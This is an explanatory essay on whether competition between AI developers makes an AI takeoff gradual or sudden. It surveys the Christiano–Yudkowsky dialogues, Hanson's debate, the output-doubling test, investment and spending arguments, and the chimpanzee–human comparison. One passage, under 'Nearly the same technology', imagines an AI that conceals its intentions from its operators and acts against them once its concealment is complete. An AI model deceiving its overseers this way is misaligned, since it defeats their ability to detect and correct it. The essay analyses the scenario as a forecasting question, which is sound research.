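# Whether competition between AI projects slows or speeds takeoff

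## What do slow and fast takeoff mean, and what counts as competition?

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from having modest effects to transforming the world. People who expect it disagree about how abrupt it will be. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher (someone who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend), expects it to be gradual, in large part because many well-funded competitors are improving AI a step at a time, so nobody should leap far beyond everything that came before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, expect it to be sudden and do not think competition would prevent that.

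In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains why the difference matters. A gradual takeoff gives people time to test AIs slightly below human level and to involve governments, but it leaves the outcome to the usual messy politics and markets. A sudden takeoff comes with little warning, so any theory of how to make AI safe has to be ready beforehand, and whoever holds the first AI to take off controls what happens next.

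### From Good to the 2021 dialogues

The mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This loop, in which AI improves AI and each gain helps produce the next, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term broadly enough to include cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Good's argument leaves open how long each round of improvement takes and whether one machine or a whole industry does the designing.

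Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They debated it again live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden takeoff). Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many people inventing many things over decades. Yudkowsky thought the transition would take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Hanson could accept that smarter machines might greatly speed up the world economy. But he found a *local* explosion implausible, meaning one in which a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources goes within weeks from a machine weaker than one person to a machine that can take over the world. The question of rivals was therefore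 part of the debate from the start, and the collected essays include one by Hanson titled "Total Tech Wars".

Hanson also expected uploaded human brains to arrive before other human-level AI, and that part of his case weakened as machine learning pulled ahead. Christiano took over the gradualist side with his February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section on a chat server, then argued with Christiano directly. Most later discussion traces back to the transcript of that exchange. The two disagreed less than the labels imply, since Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

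### The output test

"Takeoff speeds" defined slow and fast takeoff in a way that can be checked. Takeoff is *slow*, or *gradual*, if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. It is *fast* if the one-year doubling, or an equally drastic change, happens without an earlier four-year doubling. The four-year period has to end before the one-year period starts. Otherwise almost any takeoff would count as slow, because an economy that doubles in one year has normally also doubled over the four years ending with that year.

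If output doubles in T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Where it comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% | roughly the world economy now |
| 15 years | 4.7% | the fastest doubling on record, ending in 1975 |
| 8 years | 9% | Christiano expects this before the two-year doubling |
| 4 years | 19% | slow takeoff |
| 2 years | 41% | |
| 1 year | 100% | the end point of the test |

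Even a slow takeoff would therefore mean growth about four times as fast as the world has ever managed. Christiano drew these numbers from economic history. His short post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: about 1,000 years for the first, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. After that, the doubling time stopped shrinking and drifted back above 20 years. A four-year doubling would be a return to the earlier pattern of acceleration. Christiano also expected an intermediate stage. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes him as saying that AI will produce, say, 50% growth a year before it can produce 100%, and that the gap between the two is likely to be years.

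### Four questions under one word

People use "fast takeoff" for at least four claims, about when takeoff starts, how steep it is, whether it contains jumps, and whether one project ends up alone in the lead. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, distinguishes several of these and notes that a takeoff can be very rapid while staying on trend, with no group far ahead of another and no AI improving itself.

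The starting date is the easiest question to separate from the others, but people still confuse it with takeoff speed. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, the forum writer Raemon admits to having long taken "slow takeoff" to mean a longer wait before takeoff. Someone could expect nothing dramatic for forty years and then a transformation lasting months, while someone else could think takeoff has already begun and will take until 2045.

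The steepness of a takeoff can be measured by clock time or growth rates. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speeds by clock time in 2014. He called the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence (AI far beyond people in nearly every field) slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate by Bostrom's definition.

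A jump, or discontinuity, is a rise in some measure far above what its earlier trend implied. A curve can be steep without containing one. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives the example of world output, which fits a single accelerating curve over 10,000 years, although the Industrial Revolution looks sudden on that scale. Whether it counts as a jump depends on which trend one was extrapolating, so a claim about jumps means little until someone names the measure.

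The last question is who holds power after takeoff. In the extreme case, one actor has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Alexander's summary associates a fast takeoff with control by a single actor and a slow one with many actors competing. That is a plausible tendency, but it isn't part of either definition. Ten companies could all go through a fast takeoff in the same month, and a slow takeoff could still leave a single company or state dominant.

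### Why "slow" can mean sooner

In a section of his essay headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress", Christiano claims that AI will matter a great deal before it is superintelligent. The heading makes sense if the arrival date of superintelligence is held fixed. Suppose it is 2040. In a fast takeoff, AI does little to the economy until just before then. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI is already changing the world in the mid-2030s, so the "slow" curve is higher at every date before 2040, as Alexander observes in a later essay, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

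Yudkowsky called this framing "disingenuous". He argued that the two sides do not share a date for the arrival of superintelligence, because the date depends on what one believes about how AI scales. People with slow-takeoff views usually expect the big effects to come later, measured from the present. In the graph Yudkowsky considers honest, the slow line starts to rise a little before the fast line peaks, climbs gently, and reaches the top afterwards.

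This seems right about the people involved. Raemon says Christiano happened to expect both a smoother takeoff and a longer wait for it. But a gradual takeoff doesn't require a longer wait, and it may shorten the wait, because if AI becomes useful early, people will use it for AI research early, which brings the end point closer. For this reason, Raemon weakly expects smooth takeoffs to finish at an earlier date. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* reaches the same conclusion for a given difficulty of the research. Christiano's picture holds the end point fixed, while Yudkowsky's holds the present fixed. Both are legitimate, but a reader who doesn't know which is in use will misjudge whether a gradual takeoff finishes sooner or later. Raemon would replace "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp".

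### Where the test fits badly

Christiano described the fast view as economic growth going from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky replied that this was not his view. In his main scenario, growth stays at about 5% a year until everybody dies within seconds, so the statistics never include a year of 3,000% growth. An AI then turns the world into something of no value to anyone. He was willing to argue that no four-year doubling of output would come before the first one-year doubling, so long as an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as the one-year doubling.

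The test is awkward because it can come out in Christiano's favor while people are still alive to measure growth, but in Yudkowsky's main scenario it never comes out in his. Yudkowsky expects ordinary economic growth until the end, and gradualists also expect it before takeoff begins. Ordinary growth is therefore evidence against gradualism only if it continues when AI is close to superintelligence.

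Output also depends on many things besides AI. Yudkowsky gave the example of vaccines. If designing one already takes a day and the rest of the time goes to approval and paperwork, an AI that designs one in an hour changes almost nothing. He thinks world output tends to stay on trend for reasons like this, until an AI can bypass such obstacles.

Even without regulators, AI can improve smoothly and still fail the test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows much faster than the rest, so total output barely changes until AI accounts for nearly all of it. A commenter on the post calculates the threshold between passing and failing, assuming that AI is a perfect substitute for human work and that total output is the sum of what AI and humans produce.

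Suppose human output is about 1 unit a year and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 1 unit to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 of a unit, so the total grew from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years. A little ordinary growth in human output makes that a full doubling, so takeoff is slow, though only just. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and the total goes from 1.125 to 2.25. In the four years before that, AI had added only about an eighth of a unit to the total. This is a fast takeoff by the test, even though AI output grew at a steady exponential rate with no jump.

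Some researchers no longer use economic output to measure takeoff. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that world GDP is overrated as a metric, partly because people may well lose the ability to change course before growth picks up. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides, separates the speed at which AI's capabilities improve from the speed at which its impact on the world grows. These speeds could differ greatly if, as Sarma and colleagues note, the rapid gains happen inside laboratories before anyone deploys the systems. The researcher Tom Davidson measures the time from AI that could automate 20% of jobs to AI that could automate all of them, whether or not employers use it. Delays in adoption don't affect this measure, but it is much harder to observe than output. The output test is still the one both sides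 argued over, and it uses published data.

### Three senses of competition

"Competition" can mean many projects working on AI, a race between them, or rivals close behind the leader. One of these can speed takeoff while another slows it.

A *crowded field* is one in which many able, well-funded groups already pursue the same goal. Christiano's argument relies on this sense of competition: with so many people looking, somebody should find the slightly worse version first. Big steps are easier when few people are looking. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* attributes most of the Wright brothers' success to how little of the world's research effort was going into flight, which let two people make several breakthroughs in quick succession. The same post argues that crowding would not have made progress on nuclear weapons much more gradual, since a chain reaction needs all its pieces in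 place at once. Crowding therefore tends to make progress more gradual when partial versions of a technology are useful.

*Racing* means that developers hurry, spend more or take more risk because they fear being overtaken. Sarma and colleagues suggest that some of the enormous spending on AI infrastructure may reflect this fear rather than a settled belief that transformative AI is near. Carlsmith adds that incautious developers who deploy risky systems put pressure on cautious ones to follow. Racing can make takeoff steeper or start it earlier, but an earlier start does not make it gradual.

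A project can race against a single rival, even one that poses no real threat. The United States rushed the Manhattan Project because it feared a German bomb, but Germany turned out to be nowhere near building one. People also usually look to the project for evidence on whether leaders would slow down in the face of a catastrophic risk, but Shulman (2011) found little. The physicists had already calculated that the feared disaster, a runaway reaction in the atmosphere, was extremely improbable, so nobody had to choose between a decisive weapon and the safety of the world.

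The third sense concerns the *lead*, the time a follower needs to reach what the front-runner can do now. When several projects are close behind the leader, any one project is less likely to end up dominating. How much less likely depends on how steep takeoff is. If some measure of AI ability doubles every year, a project six months behind has about 70% of the leader's ability. If it doubles every month, that project has less than 2%. Ord argues that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap in this way between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. A short lead can also make all the projects go faster, because a leader worried about being overtaken has the most reason to speed up when its rivals are close.

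## Why would competition make takeoff more gradual?

Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff starts from a crowded field. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued roughly like this:

1. Many people are trying to build extremely capable AI.
2. A slightly worse version is easier to build.
3. The slightly worse version is nearly as useful.
4. So somebody builds the slightly worse version first, and people put it to use before the better one exists.

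Few people dispute that a worse version of a technology is easier to build, but it may arrive only shortly before the better one. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky gave the example of the first nuclear reactor. A pile that fell just short of a chain reaction did exist, but only an hour before the reactor worked. A lone team can pass through the almost-working stage without anyone outside noticing. That is less likely in a crowded field, because the team with the almost-working version often isn't the one that will finish the job, and it has a strong incentive to sell what it has.

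Crowding therefore affects the order in which versions arrive much more than the time between them. A larger group explores the same ideas sooner, so it could reach the worse version in March and the better one in May.

### How long the slightly worse version has

In a follow-up conversation a week later, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, tried to define that interval more precisely. Christiano proposed asking how long a given AI would need to go through a takeoff on its own. He and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI that can do it in two hours must come after one that can do it in two years, but they disagreed about whether the gap between the two would be more than two years. If it is, the slower AI finishes its takeoff before the faster one exists, and a two-hour takeoff never happens.

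Christiano guessed that the time an AI would need to complete takeoff halves about once a year. At that rate, an AI that needs two hours would arrive about 13 halvings, or 13 years, after one that needs two years, and the slower AI would have finished 11 years before the faster one arrived. Waiting for a better AI saves time only if it shortens the job by more than the wait. With yearly halving, waiting stops saving time once the job takes about 1.4 years (one year divided by the natural logarithm of 2). The first AI to finish is therefore one that needs about that long, so takeoff lasts a bit over a year, however fast later systems would have been. If the time halved every month, takeoff would last about six weeks.

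Yudkowsky doubts that the time an AI needs falls smoothly as AI improves. A weak enough AI would never succeed, so the time starts out infinite and at some point becomes finite. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky expects it to drop straight to something small, while Christiano expects it to start large and keep falling. Christiano thought this was probably the main disagreement. Competition makes takeoff more gradual only in Christiano's version, because if the time drops from infinite to two hours, there is no slower system that a competitor could have started earlier.

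### The same argument in money

Christiano also applied this argument to investors. Suppose someone can raise $X today to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months ago, it would almost certainly have been worth raising $X/2 to train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, since the backers would have had six months of enormous profits. If X is $80 billion, there should have been a $40 billion project six months ago and, by the same reasoning, a $20 billion project a year ago and a $5 billion project two years ago. A similar argument applies to governments. If an AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a rival could have spent less money earlier to gain a large military advantage and used it to seize what the owner had.

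For competition to make takeoff more gradual, the backers of a half-price AI need only expect a profit within the next few months, even if they have no theory of superintelligence. But the AI has to do something people will pay for, and its owners have to be willing to risk running it and able to sell it before a better one arrives.

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over this passage too. Yudkowsky granted that it makes sense if technology translates smoothly into ability, and ability into effects on the world, but he doesn't believe that both steps are smooth. He could imagine a company earning a lot from a superhuman translator for six months, but that wouldn't double world output, and he thought everyone would still die. He also thought that an AI able to transform the world quickly, despite bureaucratic resistance, would already be dangerous enough to set off a sudden takeoff if anyone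 ran it carelessly. He expected sensible owners to hold it back until they could use it to prevent disaster, and the $X/2 project would then earn its backers nothing.

That last point is weaker when many projects compete, since twenty owners are unlikely to all hold back if some of them are short of money. Yudkowsky also expects some owners not to hold back, but he thinks these less careful owners would set off the sudden takeoff. On his view, competition makes restraint useless without making takeoff more gradual.

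### Why heavy spending leaves less room for jumps

Investors who move early also use up the easy gains. Christiano thinks things are easier to improve when people have spent less on them. He also predicts that as AI gets close to transforming the world, people will spend so much on all the relevant technologies that they will run short of skilled workers before they run short of money.

Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold rise in a field's yearly spending adds 400 points to its best system's rating on a chess-style scale. Raising spending from A to B then adds 400 × log₁₀(B/A) points. A neglected field that goes from $1 million to $100 million gains 800 points, perhaps within a year or two of getting the money. A field that can only double its spending, because it already spends nearly all it can, gains about 120. A chess player rated 120 points above an opponent scores about twice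 as much as the opponent when they play, and one rated 800 points above scores about a hundred times as much. Only the neglected field would appear to have had a breakthrough, even though the same formula applies to both.

Christiano explains AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, by saying that hardly anyone had invested in better Go programs before. He also said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. With the invented numbers, a tenfold jump in spending adds 400 points, however well funded the field already was.

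On this account, progress is gradual because spending has little room left to rise, and a single rich monopolist could create that condition as well as many rivals could. Competition matters because it keeps projects from putting off cheap improvements. It can also raise spending quickly, which by the same reasoning would make progress jump.

The claim is about the best system in a field. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that doesn't work until someone tells its team about one missing training trick. Christiano expects this to happen all the time to individual projects but rarely at the frontier, where people have already found the easy improvements. In the follow-up discussion with colleagues, Christiano described translation, image recognition and self-driving cars as a long slog, with big jumps only in areas where few people work. Those jumps usually reach a level that isn't very important,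 which is also why few people work in those areas. Two days later, in another exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky summarized this view as allowing a secret only if the industry was tiny and the invention nearly worthless in itself.

Yudkowsky expects even rich industries to have what the investor Peter Thiel calls secrets, things that people could know but few do. An industry might spend a trillion dollars on AI but hardly any of it on the approach that leads to superintelligence. Somebody could then spend $1 billion on that approach before anyone else had spent $100 million. Christiano's argument rules out this tenfold jump only if competitors are investing in the right approach itself, and not just in similar ones.

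*Foom and Doom 1*, an essay that expects a new and far more powerful kind of AI to appear suddenly, concedes that such breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. It lists wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin among the exceptions. A commenter on the essay gives the gradualist reply that someone will have a weaker version of the new approach before anyone has a complete one. This applies the argument from a slightly worse AI to a single approach, and it works only if the weaker version impresses somebody. Yudkowsky worries that the slightly worse AI will exist but that its results won't be what persuades a board to spend $100 million on scaling up.

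### Adam Gleave's reasons for doubting jumps

Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student in AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, reached a similar conclusion from the state of AI research in August 2019. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, published his views in *Conversation with Adam Gleave*. He considered discontinuous progress extremely unlikely. Most stories about a jump depend on a sudden insight, but Gleave saw AI advancing through an accumulation of tricks and a lot of computing power. He also didn't expect a sudden increase in computing power, because well-funded organisations were already spending billions of dollars on it and designing their own chips. He thought the best case for a jump was the abrupt gain in ability that sometimes appears while a system is training. Even then, he thought developers would already have trained other systems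 that were almost as capable.

The point about chips is the spending mechanism applied to hardware, and it holds only while people keep buying chips. Gleave made an exception for another "AI winter", a slump in funding during which computers would presumably keep improving with little AI to run on them. That would create an overhang, a stock of unused resources that could let AI leap forward when funding returned. His point about near-equal systems restates an assumption Christiano's argument needs, so it isn't really separate evidence.

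Gleave doubted there would be jumps, but he leaned only slightly toward a slow takeoff and found a very fast exponential rise in output plausible. He also gave about even odds that human-level AI would need something radically different from the techniques of 2019, which is in slight tension with the idea that it will come from accumulating more tricks.

### Parts from across an economy

Hanson made a related argument in 2008 about where improvements come from. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he imagined a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It sells almost nothing, uses each round of better tools to make the next, and emerges only when it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

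The nearest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and he led a skilled team that tried to do it. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Their tools hadn't made them radically productive, even at improving their tools. Hanson doubted that they would have done much better even if they could have seen modern software. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

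If AI is like that, a project that shuts itself off to race ahead loses its best source of improvements. Reducing Suffering's *Artificial general intelligence as a continuation of existing software and societal trends* argues similarly that intelligence, like an economy, seems to emerge from many interacting components, whereas flight and nuclear weapons rest on fairly simple physical principles. In its example, an economy is the sum of 100 equally important components, and if one of them suddenly produces ten times as much, the whole economy grows by 9%.

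Hanson also listed conditions that affect the size of the best competitor's lead. The lead tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when past wins help a firm win again, and smaller when firms need inputs from each other, learn about each other's work and share standards. More competitors also shrink the best one's lead over the second best, though they widen its lead over the average. If each project's quality were an independent draw from a bell curve, the best project would lead the runner-up by an average of about 1.1 standard deviations with two projects, 0.5 with ten and 0.36 with a hundred. AI laboratories also copy one another, which should narrow the gap further.

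Yudkowsky accepted these conditions but emphasized one he added himself, "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and the advantage that builds up from past wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. An AI with enough recursivity could produce the thousands of small insights itself. Hanson saw no reason why AIs should gain more from past wins than teams of human toolmakers do.

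Even if Hanson is right, his argument is mainly about whether one project can get far ahead of the others, which is a separate question from how abrupt takeoff is.

### Nearly the same technology, much less effect

The claim that a slightly worse AI is nearly as useful is the weakest step in Christiano's argument, and Yudkowsky called it "massively invalid". An earlier AI might contain 19 of the 20 critical insights behind a later one without having 95% of its intelligence, and an AI with 95% of the intelligence might have less than a tenth of the effect.

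In his dialogue with Christiano, Yudkowsky asked where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. He also asked which earlier paper had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and led, a year before Bitcoin, to a currency with a tenth of its transactions. In the follow-up conversation, he gave the example of a car that can drive itself in 99% of road situations, which he considers almost worthless economically.

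Amazon is a poor example because a company's market value depends on whether it wins the customers. A rival with a nearly identical website can end up with nothing, even if shoppers would barely have noticed the difference. Bitcoin is a better example, since one missing idea may well have been the difference between a working currency and none. But Bitcoin was worth almost nothing at first and took years to matter.

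AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do) distinguishes the beginning of something new from a jump in progress that is already under way. Anything that starts at zero must have a beginning, but such jumps seem to be quite rare. Christiano can accept any number of beginnings if they come while the technology still has little impact. He said in 2021 that the key question is whether people build the first version before or after it would be a really big deal, and that they seem to build it somewhat before.

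Concealment is a harder objection to answer. An AI that wants to act against its operators, but can hide only 95% of the meaning of its actions, does nothing because it expects to be caught. Once it is certain it can hide everything, it goes ahead. Its ability to hide has risen by only five percentage points, perhaps over two hours, but its behaviour has changed completely. Competition doesn't make this change more gradual, because ten companies that each had the 95% version would see ten well-behaved AIs. Operators can produce the same effect by concealing what their AI can do. Yudkowsky expects them to keep quiet if it can do startling things but not enough to save the world, because they won't want to attract attention.

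This example is more relevant to warning than to profit, though. An AI that is biding its time can still write software, and refusing to would look suspicious. If it also hides some of its abilities, its owners earn less, but they still earn something. The economy could therefore grow as fast as Christiano expects right up to a disaster as sudden as the one Yudkowsky expects.

### Designing for usefulness

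In 2018, Christiano explained why he didn't treat the gap between chimpanzees and humans as a precedent for AI. He argued that whatever evolution or engineers optimise tends to improve continuously, while features that nobody is optimising can change very fast. Developers will optimise AI for usefulness, so its usefulness should improve fairly steadily even if its other features change abruptly.

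This argument answers the self-driving car example fairly well. If a system handles 99% of a job and is worthless by itself, developers who want to make money will look for ways to sell the 99%. Gleave made a similar point in his interview with AI Impacts. The most likely way he could think of for a jump to happen was that many narrow AI systems would together be much better than half of them would be. He still thought this unlikely, because people could usually fill in for the missing systems. Yudkowsky himself suggested that the 99% car could be used in fenced-off cities with no other cars on the road, but he complained that no one will build them in the real world.

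The reply also covers generality. If the ability to keep learning almost anything is extremely useful, designers will accept high cost and low speed to get it early, so the first AI to have it will be weak. Yudkowsky found this "very plausibly true", but he asked what happens when someone gives the weak system a hundred times more computing power, since the ability's usefulness doesn't guarantee that the next stage takes years. Christiano then has to rely on the argument about spending, that if everyone already spends what they can afford, nobody can suddenly provide a hundredfold increase.

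When Yudkowsky raised this again in their live discussion, Christiano said he had no strong view about whether earlier systems would contain 90% of the technology. He mainly claimed that, whatever the world-ending system does, earlier systems "could do practically the same thing". This avoids the objections about Amazon and Bitcoin, but it comes close to assuming its conclusion. If performance rises in small steps, a slightly worse system must have come first, but Yudkowsky doubts that performance will rise that way. He complained that Christiano's whole essay treats smooth progress as the default and then shows only that the arguments against it are inconclusive. Christiano bases this default on the histories of other technologies, such as computers, cars and solar panels. He regards nuclear weapons as the outer limit of what is plausible for AI.

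Useful AI also faces the regulatory obstacles that Yudkowsky raised when discussing vaccines, and he expects the same obstacles for airplanes and houses. Christiano responded with the examples of factories, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment, and Cotra added chip design and shipping logistics. Companies in these industries can often adopt AI without asking regulators or customers. Several of the industries also help produce computing power, so AI could speed up production of the computing power it uses long before it changed housing or hospitals. In the conversation with Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky conceded that if complete cycles of chip manufacturing used much more AI and nothing else slowed them down, this would matter more to a sudden takeoff than he usually imagines.

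## Should the simple arguments for fast takeoff have been enough?

Yudkowsky thinks people should never have needed a debate about investors and near-miss prototypes. In his view, a few simple arguments available by 2008 were enough to expect AI to pass humans quickly and by a wide margin. The arguments concern how little evolution separates apes from humans capable of spaceflight, the limits of human brains, and AI's ability to improve AI. Soares has defended the record of these arguments.

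### The arguments at full strength

Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago, and their brains still have the same parts. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the main anatomical difference is size. Human brains are three or four times larger, with a more developed prefrontal cortex and some different wiring, but they have no extra module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet humans reached the Moon and chimpanzees can't get a tenth of the way there.

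In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that a small addition to a chimpanzee-like mind can open up a huge range of abilities at once. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it can't have added very many in the short time it took to get from such a mind to a human one. It favoured ancestors who were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, but their descendants' brains could also handle nuclear physics and metallurgy. Yudkowsky concluded that if blind evolution could hit on such an addition, AI researchers could as well.

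Nothing suggests that human intelligence is the upper limit. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, although computers are still far less energy-efficient than brains. People are bad at some skills basic to science, such as mental arithmetic. Evolution also couldn't enlarge their brains much further, because bigger heads would have needed a wider birth canal, which would have made it hard to walk upright. An AI project that wants ten times as much computing power can sometimes connect ten times as many chips. MIRI concludes that AI is unlikely to get stuck for long at the level of the best human scientists.

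The case for fast takeoff is stronger if AI can do AI research. An AI could read its own source code and try out changes on a copy of itself, which people can't do. Yudkowsky imagines researchers assembling the working parts of a human-like mind, then giving it 100 times as many chips and running some of its thoughts 10,000 times faster. The mind would then have more brainpower than went into designing it, so it should be able to design something better.

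The simple arguments for fast takeoff don't depend on how the AI works, who builds it or when. This makes them hard to refute, but also limits what anyone can conclude from them.

### A "super conservative" argument

By the early 2020s, many people in AI safety found these points too obvious to deserve so much attention. In 2021, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky why he had spent so long on recursive self-improvement, and whether that showed poor reasoning about AGI. Soares heard similar criticism from people at OpenAI and at the funder Open Philanthropy. In Soares and Bensinger's *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Soares answers that the critics had forgotten who the argument was meant for.

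According to Soares, most people who discussed AGI around 2008 thought it was impossible, couldn't exceed humans by much, or would naturally be good. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to continue as before even after AIs could do the research. Hanson thought a superintelligence couldn't outstrip everyone else because humanity's power lay in its shared culture.

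Soares says recursive self-improvement was a "super conservative argument" to offer people like these. Someone who doubted every other route past human ability still had to explain why an AI that was good at AI research wouldn't improve itself until it left humans far behind. The first AGI didn't have to get there by rewriting itself, and Soares thinks an early AGI could be so messy that it works out how to kill everyone before it works out how to improve its own mind. He counted it as a vindication when DeepMind's AlphaZero beat humans at board games without anything like recursive self-improvement, because AI had surpassed people even sooner than the argument required.

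This works as a defence of a claim about how far AI can go, because an argument for a minimum doesn't become wrong when events exceed that minimum.

The history is more doubtful. A commenter on the post objects that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, intended to build a self-improving AI itself. The commenter cites the institute's website from about 2006 and the 2011 debate with Hanson, in which Yudkowsky jokingly called the institute the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Collier also says that Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence, before he began to worry about the dangers.

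Soares, who joined the field in 2013 or 2014, grants part of this. He thinks Yudkowsky's top guess before the rise of deep learning (training large neural networks on data) was a "seed AI", a small, clean program that takes over improving itself. He also accepts that MIRI was slow to see how far deep learning would go, and that people such as DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg did better. In January 2015, Soares gave deep learning a 10–40% chance of going all the way to AGI.

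So the idea was more than a debating point. The argument could still be valid, but this affects how much credit its authors deserve, and it matters especially for the question of competition. A small team could write a seed AI in private, with little money and no rivals close enough to notice. Deep learning needed enormous amounts of computing power, and therefore investors and customers. If self-improvement was meant only as a minimum, it implied nothing about who would build the AI. If it was what the institute mainly expected, the institute had in mind the kind of project that competition affects least, and AI developed along a different route.

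### What the chimpanzee comparison can show

Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers will be. A chimpanzee's survival depends little on designing tools or doing science. Passing on knowledge helps the group much more than it helps the teacher, and natural selection acts mainly on individuals. It also can't favour a skill just because distant descendants will need it. A simple change that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture could therefore have gone unused for a very long time. Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* also attributes the human jump to "evolution-specific reasons".

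Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance, because the human case shows that small changes can have enormous effects, whatever evolution was selecting for. He allows that current neural network training may pass through more intermediate stages than evolution did, but sees no reason why those stages should last long enough for the world economy to double.

They can both be right. Humans show that a sharp jump in ability is possible. But if the jump would have been smoother had evolution selected for technology from the start, the human case is weak evidence of how likely a jump is when engineers do the selecting.

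In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo examined Christiano's reply and gave rough probabilities for two claims. He put 50% on there being simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals that would make them much better at accumulating culture, and 30% on people continually pursuing every simple but powerful change to their AIs. He found Christiano's reply plausible but "far from fully convincing".

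The lower number is the relevant one for competition. Ngo gives the example of AI researchers who dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the networks' limitations. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it. Having many rivals helps only if they explore different ideas, because twenty laboratories that all dismiss the same idea will leave it unused for as long as one would.

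Developers also don't design modern AIs in detail. They set up a training process that produces most of the design, and they can't always specify what they want from it. They may train on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over to other work, so "developers select for usefulness" is only partly true. Cheaper computing power could make this worse, because if a new idea is worth more on a bigger computer, finding it late produces a bigger jump.

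In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, one reader calculated that Christiano's reply has a 15% chance of holding up if it needs a yes to both questions and the answers are independent. The reader asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards Yudkowsky. Ngo answered that with each further level of argument about an argument, he became less sure that he was still arguing about the right thing. His worry was fair, because other readers thought a yes to the chimpanzee question supported a fast takeoff. They reasoned that if a small change could transform chimpanzees, a small change might also transform AIs.

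Another commenter thought Ngo was wrong to focus on how good developers are at finding improvements. In the commenter's view, progress would be gradual even if developers were as clumsy as evolution, so long as they kept choosing the more useful system. Ngo then proposed a thought experiment in which monkeys are bred for progress towards a technological civilisation, and asked whether they would get there more gradually than humans did. The commenter thought they would, at least if the breeders could reward signs of intelligence along the way. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking they would not.

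### Was the jump really about culture?

By September 2021, Ngo had an explanation of the human jump that favoured Christiano's view. In a document that he and Yudkowsky discussed in comments, Ngo argued that human and chimpanzee brains are too similar, and diverged too recently, for humans to have acquired a radically new way of thinking. He thought the large difference was culture, which depends heavily on how accurately each generation copies the one before.
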